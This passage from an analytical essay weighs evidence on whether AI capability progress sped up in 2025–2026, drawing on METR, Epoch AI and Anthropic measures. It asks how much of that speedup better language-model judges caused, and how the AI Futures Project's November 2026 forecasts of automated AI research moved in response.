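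| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | Doubled every 210 days, 2019–2025 | Doubled every 135 days in 2025 |
| ECI, best public models | 6 points a year, models without reasoning | 14 points a year since September 2024 |
| Anthropic's internal index, Anthropic models | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 |
| The same index, all developers | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.4 times as fast since October 2025 |

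Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 for Anthropic. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

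Matt's point about secrecy looks stronger in light of this report. Secrecy can hide the newest models, but it cannot hide a method's effect once a laboratory releases the model, because the model's scores include that effect whether or not anyone knows its cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

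Progress has clearly been faster than the trend from before 2024. Public models have roughly matched the trend of 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have probably improved faster than that.

### One faster trend, many causes

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later results. On three of four measures, two separate straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started with a jump and was two to three times as steep. In the toy model's terms, something raised both the level and the slope. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the analysis cannot determine the current rate of growth.

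The analysis cannot identify a cause either. In the same few months, developers began to use more compute for each answer, did more reinforcement learning, and trained models to reason at length. Since then, OpenAI's base models have started to improve much faster at predicting text, and AI systems have taken over part of the research. At least five causes could have contributed to the ECI's extra 8 points a year. The contribution from judges could be anything from most of the gain to none of it, or negative if bad judges held some models back.

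The timing of the acceleration in AI progress gives little support to the idea that judges caused it. Epoch AI dated the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a smaller one in METR's time horizon to October 2024. Scalar reward models had already been standard since 2022, and the first papers on trained reasoning judges came out a year after the ECI accelerated. A laboratory might have used such judges earlier without saying so, but there is no evidence that one did. The timing also counts against the idea that AI help with research started the acceleration. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst argues that the acceleration began at least 18 months before AI could have sped up the researchers.

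The kinds of task that improved point towards automatic checks. Epoch's three accelerating measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can recognize a correct answer. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is not what developers have been training for. (Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for it, so it could have missed a change.)

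If better judges were the main driver, we would expect progress to speed up on tasks that only a judge can score. The available measures could easily miss this because most use automatic scoring. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when graders assess all of their work than when a program scores it, but this compares results at one point in time and doesn't show a trend. Judges can also help on tasks that a program can check, as Xiaomi's did when it ranked attempts that had already passed the tests. The pattern is therefore some evidence, though not strong evidence, against a large contribution from judges.

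Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a way to think about size. Effective compute $E$ is training compute $C$ times a multiplier $M$ for better methods, so their growth rates add up:

$$E=C\times M,\qquad g_E=g_C+g_M$$

If overall growth doubles and training compute grows no faster than before, the multiplier has to grow $2+g_E/g_M$ times as fast. This is 3 times as fast if better methods previously supplied half of the growth, and 2.5 times if they supplied two thirds, which matches Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3.

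A better judge is one contribution to $M$. Greenblatt's conversion treats a factor of 4 as half a year of progress, so a judge would have to double the effectiveness of all training compute to add a quarter of a year. The token rewards tested on medical questions might save 25% of the compute in a reinforcement learning run. Even if reinforcement learning used all the training compute, this saving would be worth about five weeks, and only once. To keep the trend twice as steep, laboratories would have to find much larger gains repeatedly.

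### The forecasts of November 2026

Forecasters have abandoned the earlier trend, but for a different reason. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration came from AI, meaning AI that helps with research, not AI that supplies rewards. It also thought that other factors had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical one. Crediting AI with 80% of the 0.9 by which METR's multiple of 1.9 exceeds 1 gives almost the same number, 1.72.

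The figure surprised Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Their views had moved unevenly until then. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had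 also become less willing to rely on METR's time horizon, because nobody knew what task length would amount to automated coding.

After the November update, all of its authors expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They reached these dates in several ways:

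- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to investigate, gives late 2027 at the latest, even with no further acceleration.
- Extending the speedup that laboratory staff report from using AI gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027.
- Keeping only those runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later if the runs must also match a smaller speedup in May.

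The first three methods extend recent trends, so they already include whatever language-model judges contributed during that time. The full model adds a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A straight line misses this kind of growing contribution, and the authors had a measurement to support it, though an uncertain one. None of their methods includes a separate term for language-model judges.

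The faster pace may also be temporary. Popst suggests that laboratories are scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points, which brings quick gains at first. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated figures, likewise projected that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of compute spending. Neither the public ECI scores up to August nor METR's work at Anthropic shows this slowdown yet. If it comes, a forecaster who had credited the recent pace to better judges would have mistaken a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning for a lasting improvement in its rewards.

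Matt's 18 to 24 months end between about April and October 2027. On the evidence so far, the test will support his prediction, because systems trained by reinforcement learning have made substantial gains. But those gains could come from more efficient reinforcement learning, more of it, or better base models, and the test does not distinguish among these. A prediction about judges would have to be more specific, for example that newer judges will produce larger gains than older ones with the same base model and compute, especially in work that no program can check.
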